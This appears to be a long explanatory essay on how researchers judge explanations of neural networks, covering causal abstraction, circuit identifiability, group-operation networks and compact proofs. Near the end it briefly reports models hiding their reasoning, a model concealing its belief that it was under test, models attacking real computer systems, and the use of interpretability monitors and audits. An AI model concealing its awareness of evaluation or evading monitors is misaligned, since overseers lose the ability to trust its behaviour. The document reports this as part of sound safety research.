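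Researchers who work on larger models generally tolerate more error. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate individual attention heads in models with up to three billion weights. When they replaced a quarter of a model's heads with these programs, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by an average of 16% in the best case. They say this has no substantial effect on the model's behaviour, though a compiler developer would not say that about a program whose output had changed.

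Researchers can sometimes prove how closely an account matches a network, rather than only testing it on sample inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work that uses neural network verification to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a continuous range of inputs. So far, such proofs work only for small models.

N(x) differs from the absolute value of x by 0.02x when x is positive and by 0.03 times the size of x when it is negative, which proves that "the absolute value, to within 3%" is true for every input. The difference stays within 0.5 only for inputs from about −16.7 to 25. If we round the outputs to whole numbers, the absolute value matches the network on every whole number from −16 to 24, but on only about a fifth of those from −100 to 100.

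## Do the network's internal computations single out one program?

Psychologists sometimes show a child two pairs of pictures and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. Call the pictures a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, and suppose for now that there are only two kinds of picture, 0 and 1. One program compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results:

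b₁ = (a₁ = a₂)

b₂ = (a₃ = a₄)

answer = (b₁ = b₂)

Each bracket is 1 if the two things in it are equal and 0 if they differ. Another program crosses the pairs:

e₁ = (a₁ = a₃)

e₂ = (a₂ = a₄)

answer = (e₁ = e₂)

Both programs answer 1 exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all 16 inputs. They can disagree when there are more than two kinds of picture. For the input 0, 0, 1, 2, the paired program answers 0, because one pair matches and the other doesn't, while the crossed program answers 1. A network trained only on 0s and 1s could be running either program, and its outputs on those inputs won't show which, so researchers look at the steps between input and output.

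### A swap inside a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small network for this task, with weights they chose by hand. Its first four units are

h₁ = ReLU(a₁ − a₂),  h₂ = ReLU(a₂ − a₁)

h₃ = ReLU(a₃ − a₄),  h₄ = ReLU(a₄ − a₃)

If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the rest of the network computes

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

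The answer is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive.

No single unit holds b₁. We hypothesize that h₁ and h₂ hold it together, and that b₁ is 1 when they are equal. To test this, we run the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copy h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run, and let the network finish. We then copy b₁ between runs of the program in the same way and check whether the program's output matches the network's.

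| | Input | b₁ | b₂ | Program's answer | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |

After the swap, p and q are both 1, so y = ReLU(0 − 1.98) = 0, and the network outputs 1. The paired program also outputs 1, although both original outputs were 0.

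In the crossed program, e₁ is 1 for both inputs, so swapping it leaves the output at 0. The network outputs 1, so h₁ and h₂ do not hold the crossed program's e₁.

A program is a causal abstraction of a network if every such change has matching effects. More exactly, there must be a mapping τ from the network's activations to the program's variables, and a matching ω between changes to the network and changes to the program, such that for every change i

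τ(the network's run after change i) = the program's run after change ω(i).

Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. With 16 base inputs and 16 source inputs, there are 256 possible swaps of b₁, and all of them give the predicted output. For the claim about e₁, 128 of 256 do, which is no better than chance.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a related test. It replaces activations with ones from another input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network still performs as well. In this network, h₁ and h₂ can represent "different" as either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so exchanging the two should not affect the answer, and it doesn't, because p is 1 either way.

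### Variables spread over several neurons

Trained networks seldom separate their variables this neatly. Geiger, with two other groups of co-authors, had earlier trained a network on a richer version of the picture task and looked for separate groups of neurons that held b₁ and b₂. They found none, but the paired program did fit after they rotated the space of activations, that is, described it with different axes.

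Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and the variable of interest is their sum. We can describe the same state by the sum, 4, and the difference, 2. If the source run has a sum of 10, we replace 4 with 10, keep the difference at 2, and convert back to get neuron values of 6 and 4. This changes the variable but preserves the other information in the two neurons.

Researchers usually don't know which rotation they need, so they use gradient descent to find one that makes as many swaps as possible produce the output expected from the program. With this method, called distributed alignment search, part of the explanation also comes from training.

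### Counting the explanations of tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of this kind are identifiable, meaning that only one fits the evidence. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly.

They searched in two directions. In one, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. In the other, they started with a program made of logic gates and looked for units that passed every swap test for the program's variables.

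| What they counted in the XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent readings of a circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in all |
| Ways to place two candidate programs so that every swap works | 159 |

Both candidate programs had perfect placements. All of these explanations are of the same set of weights, so they do not depend on the freedom to reorder or rescale a network's units.

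A second XOR network shows that some of the readings come from the choice of cut-off. One of its units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are. To read this unit as a logic gate, someone has to choose the activity level above which it counts as 1. A cut-off of −0.003 makes it "not both", and a cut-off of 0.321 makes it "neither". Either reading fits the rest of the circuit if the later units are given suitable readings too. With three levels, the unit could be described as tracking how many inputs are on, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only 0 and 1.

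Other readings hardly differ. In the same circuit, a later unit can be read as "P or Q" or as "P", where P means "not both inputs are true" and Q means "neither input is true". Since P is true whenever Q is, the two readings always agree. The totals therefore overstate the number of different readings.

For this second network, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR. The swap tests ruled out most of them, but four had a placement that passed, so the tests did not single out one formula.

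As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

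Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a different one. They add that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Mappings that do the program's work

Rotations are fairly limited mappings. More flexible ones can make a program seem present when it isn't. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a program computes b₁ and stores it where nothing reads it. Separately, it computes the final answer d in one step from all four pictures and outputs d. This program never works out whether the second pair matches.

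Even so, an analyst can calculate b₂ from the two stored values, since b₂ = (b₁ = d). If b₁ is 1 and d is 0, then b₂ is 0. The analyst rewrites the stored pair (b₁, d) as (b₁, b₂), swaps in a b₁ of 0 from another run, and converts back. The new d is (0 = 0), or 1, and the program outputs 1, as the paired program would. The two programs' outputs match for every such swap. However, the analyst's conversion compares b₁ with b₂, which the program itself never does.

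Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that something similar is possible for almost any network and any program for the same task. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
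- The network has enough room for the program's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, a mapping can then recover the original input from the activations, compute whatever the program would compute, and produce new activations that lead to the required output. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are usually reasonable, though some networks don't meet them.

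Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. One task was completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed program has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible mapping, the program passed essentially every swap test on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping fitted the model almost perfectly from the start.

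Rotations gave a more believable result, with accuracy that rose roughly as the model learned the task. This is some reason to allow only rotations, or linear mappings more generally, but a linear mapping can miss variables that some networks store in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that record which symbol appeared as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a restricted mapping may miss something real, while an unrestricted one can find anything, and there is no agreed level of restriction in between. Researchers who train classifiers to read information out of activations argued about the same problem for years without settling it.

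Geiger and colleagues reply that the mapping must be restricted for the result to explain anything. They accept that a network "implements" a program in a minimal sense under any mapping, because the mapping lets people control the network as the program describes. Philosophers have long worried that a loose enough definition makes every physical object run every program. Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation must also help people predict what the network will do in new cases, which depends on using variables that are natural for the network. For example, if a network really computes b₁ and b₂, we can expect it to handle the input 0, 0, 1, 2 as long as it can tell whether 1 and 2 are the same.

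One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this. A flexible mapping failed when they tested it on sentences with names it had not been trained on. The new inputs do have to differ enough from the training inputs, though, because the mappings worked well on new sentences that used familiar names.

### A dispute over rearrangements

Between 2023 and 2024, three groups of researchers studied the same kind of small network and gave three accounts of how it works.

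Five books on a shelf can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Combined this way, the 120 rearrangements form a mathematical group called S₅. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It receives two rearrangements as arbitrary labels and must output the label of their combination.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks through group representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the members. On a 12-hour clock, for example, we can represent each hour as a turn of 30 degrees. Nine hours plus five hours is a turn of 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which ends in the same place as a turn of 60 degrees, or two o'clock. To score a possible answer c, we turn back by c hours and add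 up the diagonal of the resulting matrix:

score(c) = 2 cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)).

This value is 2 for two o'clock, about 1.73 for three o'clock, and lower still for hours further away. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network does the same with the matrices for S₅. On their account, its input weights look up a matrix for each rearrangement, its hidden layer multiplies the two matrices, and its output weights compute the scores.

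The researchers had good evidence. The group S₅ has seven indivisible representations, from which all its others are built. The scores predicted from two of these accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing the rest of the variation reduced the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70%. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly the number needed for one set of 4-by-4 matrices and one set of single numbers.

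In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found that most hidden units respond to only a few categories of rearrangement, called cosets, such as the rearrangements that move a certain book to a certain place.

A typical unit adds two numbers. One depends on where the first rearrangement moves a given book, and the other depends on where the second rearrangement gets the book it puts in a target place. Both numbers come from the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4, and they cancel if the two places are the same. For example, 2 and −2 add up to 0, which means the book reaches the target place, while 2 and 4 add up to 6, which means it doesn't. There are 25 combinations of book and target place, and knowing which of them occur is enough to identify any rearrangement.

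Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and tested the account by changing them. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers throughout a network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. ReLU turns every negative sum into 0, so a unit can respond to "the book is elsewhere" as if it were "the book is there". Replacing ReLU with the absolute value made the loss even smaller, as expected if the account is right.

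They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except when the matrices were single numbers. They argued that the outputs resemble the scores from representations because counting shared cosets gives similar values. They also observed that S₅ has 156 subgroups, the smaller groups from which cosets are built, but only seven basic representations, so cosets and representations cannot correspond one to one.

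Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had missed. The 4-by-4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space among themselves, much as the rearrangements reorder books. A typical unit's input weights correspond to the positions of these points along one line as the matrices move them. The weights fit a representation because matrices move the points, and they fit cosets because many rearrangements leave a given point in the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they have both of the properties that the earlier groups described.

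They also worked out how the units combine, which neither earlier account had fully explained. Their account shows why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one set of 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The set learned more often needs only five points, so a complete circuit takes 5² = 25 units. The other needs ten points, so it takes 100 units.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The simplest way to calculate this minimum is to try all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. If an explanation captures how the network works, it should provide shortcuts. Across 100 networks, the program based on their explanation took about a third as long as trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but gave no useful guarantee for about half.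 Many of the networks in that half did not fit the explanation.

The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed only 0% every time. This does not refute the account, because the researchers may have translated it into a proof badly. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' changes on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. So although Stander and colleagues' experiments could have refuted the account, their results were only weak evidence for it.

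More recent work supports parts of both readings. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each hidden unit towards a single basic representation, whatever the group. The proof covers networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU, train on every possible pair and start from random weights. It explains why representations appear but doesn't address cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports approximate cosets in networks trained on clock-style addition. Researchers had previously explained these networks through rotations.

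### Comparing networks without naming the program

Telling whether two networks work the same way may be easier than describing how they work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a test for whether two networks work the same way. The test makes variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect the task, so each variant should still run the same program as the original. It then checks whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variants or those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.

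If the two networks run the same program, a network should resemble its own variant more closely only about half the time. Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times that the variant is closer in n rounds, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the variant is closer half the time, s equals n and the score is 1. When it is always closer, s equals 2n and the score is 0.

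Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks with known programs. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Pairs of transformers built from the same program scored high. Pairs built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs built from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two programs are.

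They then tested trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on completing sentences with the right name. Pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, compared with 0.13 for pairs from different families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the results to one more than ten times its size.

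But two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. Making variants of a model also required first finding a circuit, the parts of the model that matter for the task, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many such circuits. Because the test compares activations linearly, it could miss a match between networks that store the same variable in different ways.

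### Are some variables natural?

Both the dilemma and the reply to it depend on whether networks have natural variables. One reason to expect them is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If we rotate the activations before applying ReLU and rotate them back afterwards, we generally get a different result than if we apply ReLU directly, so individual neurons are special among the directions in activation space. Another reason, at least for group tasks, is He and colleagues' theorem that training assigns one basic representation to each unit.

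The evidence from language models is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite Karpathy's 2015 demonstration that a single neuron in a language model can carry meaningful information, and later studies in which extreme activations lined up with individual neurons. They describe most of this evidence as indirect and also cite work showing that one neuron often responds to several concepts.

Individual neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, but some variables are spread over many neurons. In the network trained on pairs of pictures, for example, such variables appeared only after a rotation.

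Natural variables would not be enough to single out a program, either. Méloux and colleagues read circuits as logic gates, with one gate per unit and no rotations, and still found tens of thousands of readings. Someone who knows what every neuron responds to still has to decide which differences in its activation matter and how the neurons work together. In the group networks, two teams agreed on what many of the units responded to but disagreed about the program.

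Natural variables may also differ from one network to another. Simon and colleagues expect a scientific theory of deep learning partly because representations recur across models. Chughtai and colleagues found representations in all their networks, but how many appeared, which ones, and in what order varied between training runs. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand the others.

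### Rival sources and the historical record

Compiled software can also have more than one explanation. Two C functions for calculating window trim, one with a helper called `around` and one without, can compile to the same two instructions. Swapping values inside the binary would not reveal which one the programmer wrote, because the binary has no separate step for `around` to test. The original source file, an old backup or the programmer's memory would reveal it.

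That record gives the question "which program is this?" a definite answer that people can look up, though it doesn't make the other function a worse description of the binary.

Sun and Toneva had such a record for their sorting and counting networks because they had written the programs themselves, but nobody had one for the networks trained on S₅. Wu and colleagues made progress on those networks only because the earlier accounts had left out details still visible in the weights. If the two readings had explained every weight equally well, researchers would have had no record to help them choose between the two.

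## What standards of correctness remain when there is no original?

People can judge a decompiler's output without comparing it with the original source file. DeCompCert's theorems, for example, relate the recovered program only to the assembly code. Some standards for decompiled software therefore still apply to a trained network, which never had a source file.

| Standard for decompiled software | For a trained network |
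|---|---|
| Same text as the original | Undefined, because there is no original text |
| Recompiles to the same binary | Unavailable, because training takes examples as input, not a program |
| Same behaviour on every input in a stated set | Survives, with the network itself as the reference |
| Same results on tested inputs | Survives as match accuracy |
| Proved simulation | Survives, if someone can find a proof for a network of that size |
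| Readability | Survives as an aim, but there is no original to measure it against |

Retraining cannot replace recompiling as a test of a recovered program. Suppose we run the recovered program on the training inputs, use its answers as labels, and train a new network with the same architecture and random seed. Training uses only the program's answers, so two programs that agree on those inputs produce the same labels and, in an exact rerun, the same weights. We therefore can't tell from the result which of the two programs the original network was running.

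To prove a simulation, Priya and colleagues had to show that the recovered program and the assembly start in matching states, that each step of the program matches some sequence of assembly steps, and that both end with the same result. A network's activations rarely match a simple program's variables exactly, so a proof about a network usually has to allow some error at each layer and track how the errors grow.

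Readability is harder to judge without an original. Researchers could say that Decaf's name `area` was wrong because the programmer had called the number `size`. A hidden unit in a trained network has no original name, so if someone calls it "the carry", others can only ask whether it behaves like a carry and whether the name helps.

Without the original source code, researchers can still test whether a proposed explanation of a network behaves the same way as the network. A copy of the weights also passes this test, so they need some other way to tell an explanation from a copy.

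### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that understanding a network should make it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the list 3, 17, 20, 21, the 21 gets about 77% of the attention and the 20 about 22%, so the networks mostly copy 21.

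Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This proof is perfect but very long, and it requires no understanding. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip cases and assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. It produces a guaranteed minimum, b, with

b ≤ the network's true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to calculate b. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks:

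| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Skip lists with four different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding minimums | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The 34-million-operation proof relies on attention taking an average. In the list 5, 9, 40, 12, a mixture of 5 and 9 can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. So it is roughly enough to check lists that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. The 2-million-operation proofs also rely on numbers well below the largest getting little attention. They group these numbers and assume that the most harmful one is always present.

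Adding the smallest values of separate parts often underestimates the smallest value of their sum. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two parts. One part is always 10 and the other is 0, but which is which varies. The lead is always 10, but the smallest values of the two parts add up to 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this underestimate by moving what the parts share into one of them before taking the minimums. This doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

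The explanation evidently captures a lot, since using it makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It must also leave something out, since the shortest proofs lower the guarantee much more. Some of those proofs treat the attention scores as a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they didn't know how the weights perform the copying.

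Wu and colleagues used this method to compare explanations of the networks trained on rearrangements, and they required their checking program to give a valid minimum even when the explanation was false. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others. It then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If that difference is too small to overturn the lead, the real network must also give the right answer. A bad explanation makes the difference large, so the minimum is still valid but too low to be useful.

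*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for comparing explanations of networks, says that compact proofs assess accuracy and simplicity together. But these proofs are about how well a network does its task, so they need a definition of the right answer, and an explanation of why the network makes certain mistakes would earn no credit. If we instead defined the recovered program's answer as the right one, the same kind of proof would guarantee a minimum rate at which the network's answers match the program's.

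The main obstacle is that small errors compound. Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simple approximation, then assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

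*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the proofs, which people previously had to write by hand for each network and task. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers with one shared list of features. If εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, then

εₗ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and tₗ is the new error it introduces. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single layer of a small language model that writes stories, but not for the whole model.

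Part of tₗ comes from features that affect the same neuron at once. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. Reducing the overlap should make proofs easier, but this approach has not yet produced a useful proof for a full model.

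### The length of an explanation

A simpler approach is to measure the explanation itself. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data has the smallest total of

(length of the program) + (length of the corrections it needs).

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes improving an explanation by reducing its description length, which can be measured. A copy of the weights needs no corrections but is very long, so it rightly scores badly.

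The best program still depends on the range of inputs. On whole numbers from −16 to 24, "the absolute value of x" matches the rounded outputs of the small network N(x), so it needs no corrections and is the shorter program. From −100 to 100, it needs 160 corrections, which make it much longer than the program with slopes of 0.98 and −1.03.

A statement's length also depends on the language it is written in. Logicians can write "A if and only if B" as A ↔ B, but they can also build every logical statement from the single operation "not both". *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, uses A ↔ B to show how long such translations become. The usual translation has 12 letters instead of two. The paper also accepts that zipping a text doesn't amount to understanding it, and concludes that compression alone does not determine what someone has understood.

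*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of human readers. A ten-line program that takes a million steps to follow is simple by these measures, but few people would learn much from it.

### Predicting the effect of new changes

Swap tests can make an explanation look better than it is if researchers used the same swaps to find it. A more demanding test is to settle on the explanation first, then use it to predict the effect of a kind of change that nobody used to build it.

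For example, in the program paired with the hand-built network for comparing pairs of pictures, b₁ is 1 if the first two pictures match. All 256 swaps were consistent with the reading that b₁ is 1 when the units h₁ and h₂ are equal. But when every picture is a 0 or a 1, the two units are equal only if both are 0, so the same swaps are also consistent with the reading that b₁ is 1 when both units are 0.

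We can tell the two readings apart by setting both units to 1, a combination no input produces, and computing the network's output from its formula.

| h₃, h₄ | Prediction if b₁ means "equal" | Prediction if b₁ means "both 0" | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second reading is right both times, and the first is wrong both times. But if we set h₁ to 200 and h₂ to 0, and leave h₃ and h₄ at 0 and 1, the second reading predicts 1 and the network outputs 0, because its formula contains a factor of 0.99 that matters when the numbers are that large. Few people would reject the second reading over this, since pictures numbered 0 and 1 never produce an activation close to 200. Someone still has to decide which changes to the activations an explanation should cover.

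A prediction is also weak evidence if it comes true even for networks that the explanation doesn't fit, as Stander and colleagues' predictions did. Lehmann's test on networks written by language models was better in one respect, because Lehmann made the predictions before disabling any parts and some were wrong, which shows that the test could catch mistakes.

Most tests on large models use a weaker standard. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) tests descriptions of neurons partly by using them to predict when the neurons fire. Such predictions are useful, but they don't show what the rest of the network does with a neuron's output. The description "The first picture is a 1 and the second is a 0" predicts h₁ perfectly on pictures of 0s and 1s, and would do so even if nothing in the network read h₁.

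Researchers sometimes hold out inputs for testing, as Sutter and colleagues did with unfamiliar names, but they seem to hold out whole kinds of intervention much less often.

### Fitness for a stated purpose

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to aim mainly to understand networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components produce behaviour. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the previous year. It now focuses more on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

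Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic needs to investigate incidents, including some in which its models attacked real computer systems. Investigators can often find out what led a model to act as it did without a full account of the network.

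In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This restores a kind of round trip, although it goes from activations to text and back, not from a program to weights.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true. The two models could in principle learn to use a phrase as a code for something else, and the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped them find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents that used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned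 model also did better than the baselines.

How accurate the descriptions need to be depends on their use. An investigator who treats them as leads can tolerate some false descriptions, because other evidence will expose them. A monitor that acts without human review needs known rates of false alarms and missed cases. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

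Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons in language models and used them, without further training, to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. The neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

A year before Lindsey's update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025), the team committed to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the experiments as proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problems and can be tested on today's models.

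However, a proxy can fail to measure what developers care about. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and may judge a method by whether the model stops answering questions about that knowledge correctly. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Hiding it is enough if the purpose is to stop the model answering those questions as people normally ask them, but not if the purpose is to make sure that nobody can get the knowledge out.

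### Three views of what an explanation can be right about

Some researchers think there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs, regardless of what an explanation is for. They can point out that changing an activation has a definite effect, which some explanations predict wrongly. They can also argue that networks have natural parts. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became interpretable after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

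Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but thinks some people overstated it. In particular, the jump from 1.7% to 90% of language-model neurons being interpretable was not a like-for-like comparison. Even if the neurons were readable, researchers would still need to decide how to describe what they do together, and the accounts of the rearrangement networks differed on this. Simon and colleagues also note that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", so researchers who agree that there is a fact may disagree about what would count as stating it.

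Others think that an explanation is correct only relative to a purpose. Their best argument is that people cannot say whether two networks run the same algorithm until they choose a level of detail. Sun and Toneva found that defining equivalence without choosing one leads to absurd results. Their four sorting programs all use the same method if we only want to know whether the network sorts or counts, but they use four different methods if we want to know how it sorts.

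An explanation can still be wrong on this view. Once someone has chosen the level of detail, an explanation that calls a counting network a sorting network is wrong. The more serious objection is that people may not know in advance what they will need the explanation for. An account that leaves out a rarely used back door, for example, may be adequate until somebody uses the back door.

The remaining view is that the weights are the only program and every shorter account describes something slightly different. The compounding errors in compact proofs are good evidence for this view. If the reason thousands of small errors cancel out can't be stated briefly, no short program can include it. The commentary *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

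The networks that find the largest of four numbers show how much of a trained network a short account can cover. If the exact list of weights is the program, then reordering the hidden units changes the program, even though every output stays the same.

The second view fits the evidence best. The successful explanations of trained networks hold at a particular level of detail, leave something out, and can be refuted by experiment. If researchers find complete and exact accounts of large networks, the first view will look much stronger.

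### What a correctness claim should state

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an unusually precise definition of a faithful explanation. They study replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model using a short list of active features that people can label. A replacement is δ-equivalent to the original part if, for every activation H in a stated set,

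the largest difference between original(H) and replacement(H) is at most δ.

This specifies both the inputs and the tolerance. The inputs matter because labels can change even when a sentence's meaning barely changes. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for biological cultures. After a slight rewording, the main features were about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

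Ladner and Althoff used replacement networks for GPT-2 and built the stated sets by replacing words in sentences with synonyms. Retraining one replacement reduced the δ they could guarantee by about 90%. Yet they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that these would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. They think GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since changing one word to a synonym altered its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

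A small δ therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. Nor does stability guarantee a faithful one. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a replacement that always activated the same features would be perfectly stable and tell an auditor nothing. A claim about how a network works should also state its level of detail and the internal checks that support it. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues provide enough information to write such a claim:

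| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All 16,777,216 lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each counted equally |
| Tolerance | The network outputs the largest number for at least 95.31% of lists, on average over 151 networks |
| Level of detail | Attention rises with the size of a number, and the network copies what it attends to. The claim does not cover how the weights do the copying |
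| Internal check | Removing the effect of position on the attention scores changes average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93% |

The explanation is weakest for small numbers. In a typical network, the copying step is sure to favour the number it copies only when that number is about 7 or more. All four numbers are below 7 in 2,401 lists, about 0.01% of the total. The guarantee would still hold if the network got every one of these lists wrong, so anyone who plans to use the network on small numbers needs a separate claim about them.
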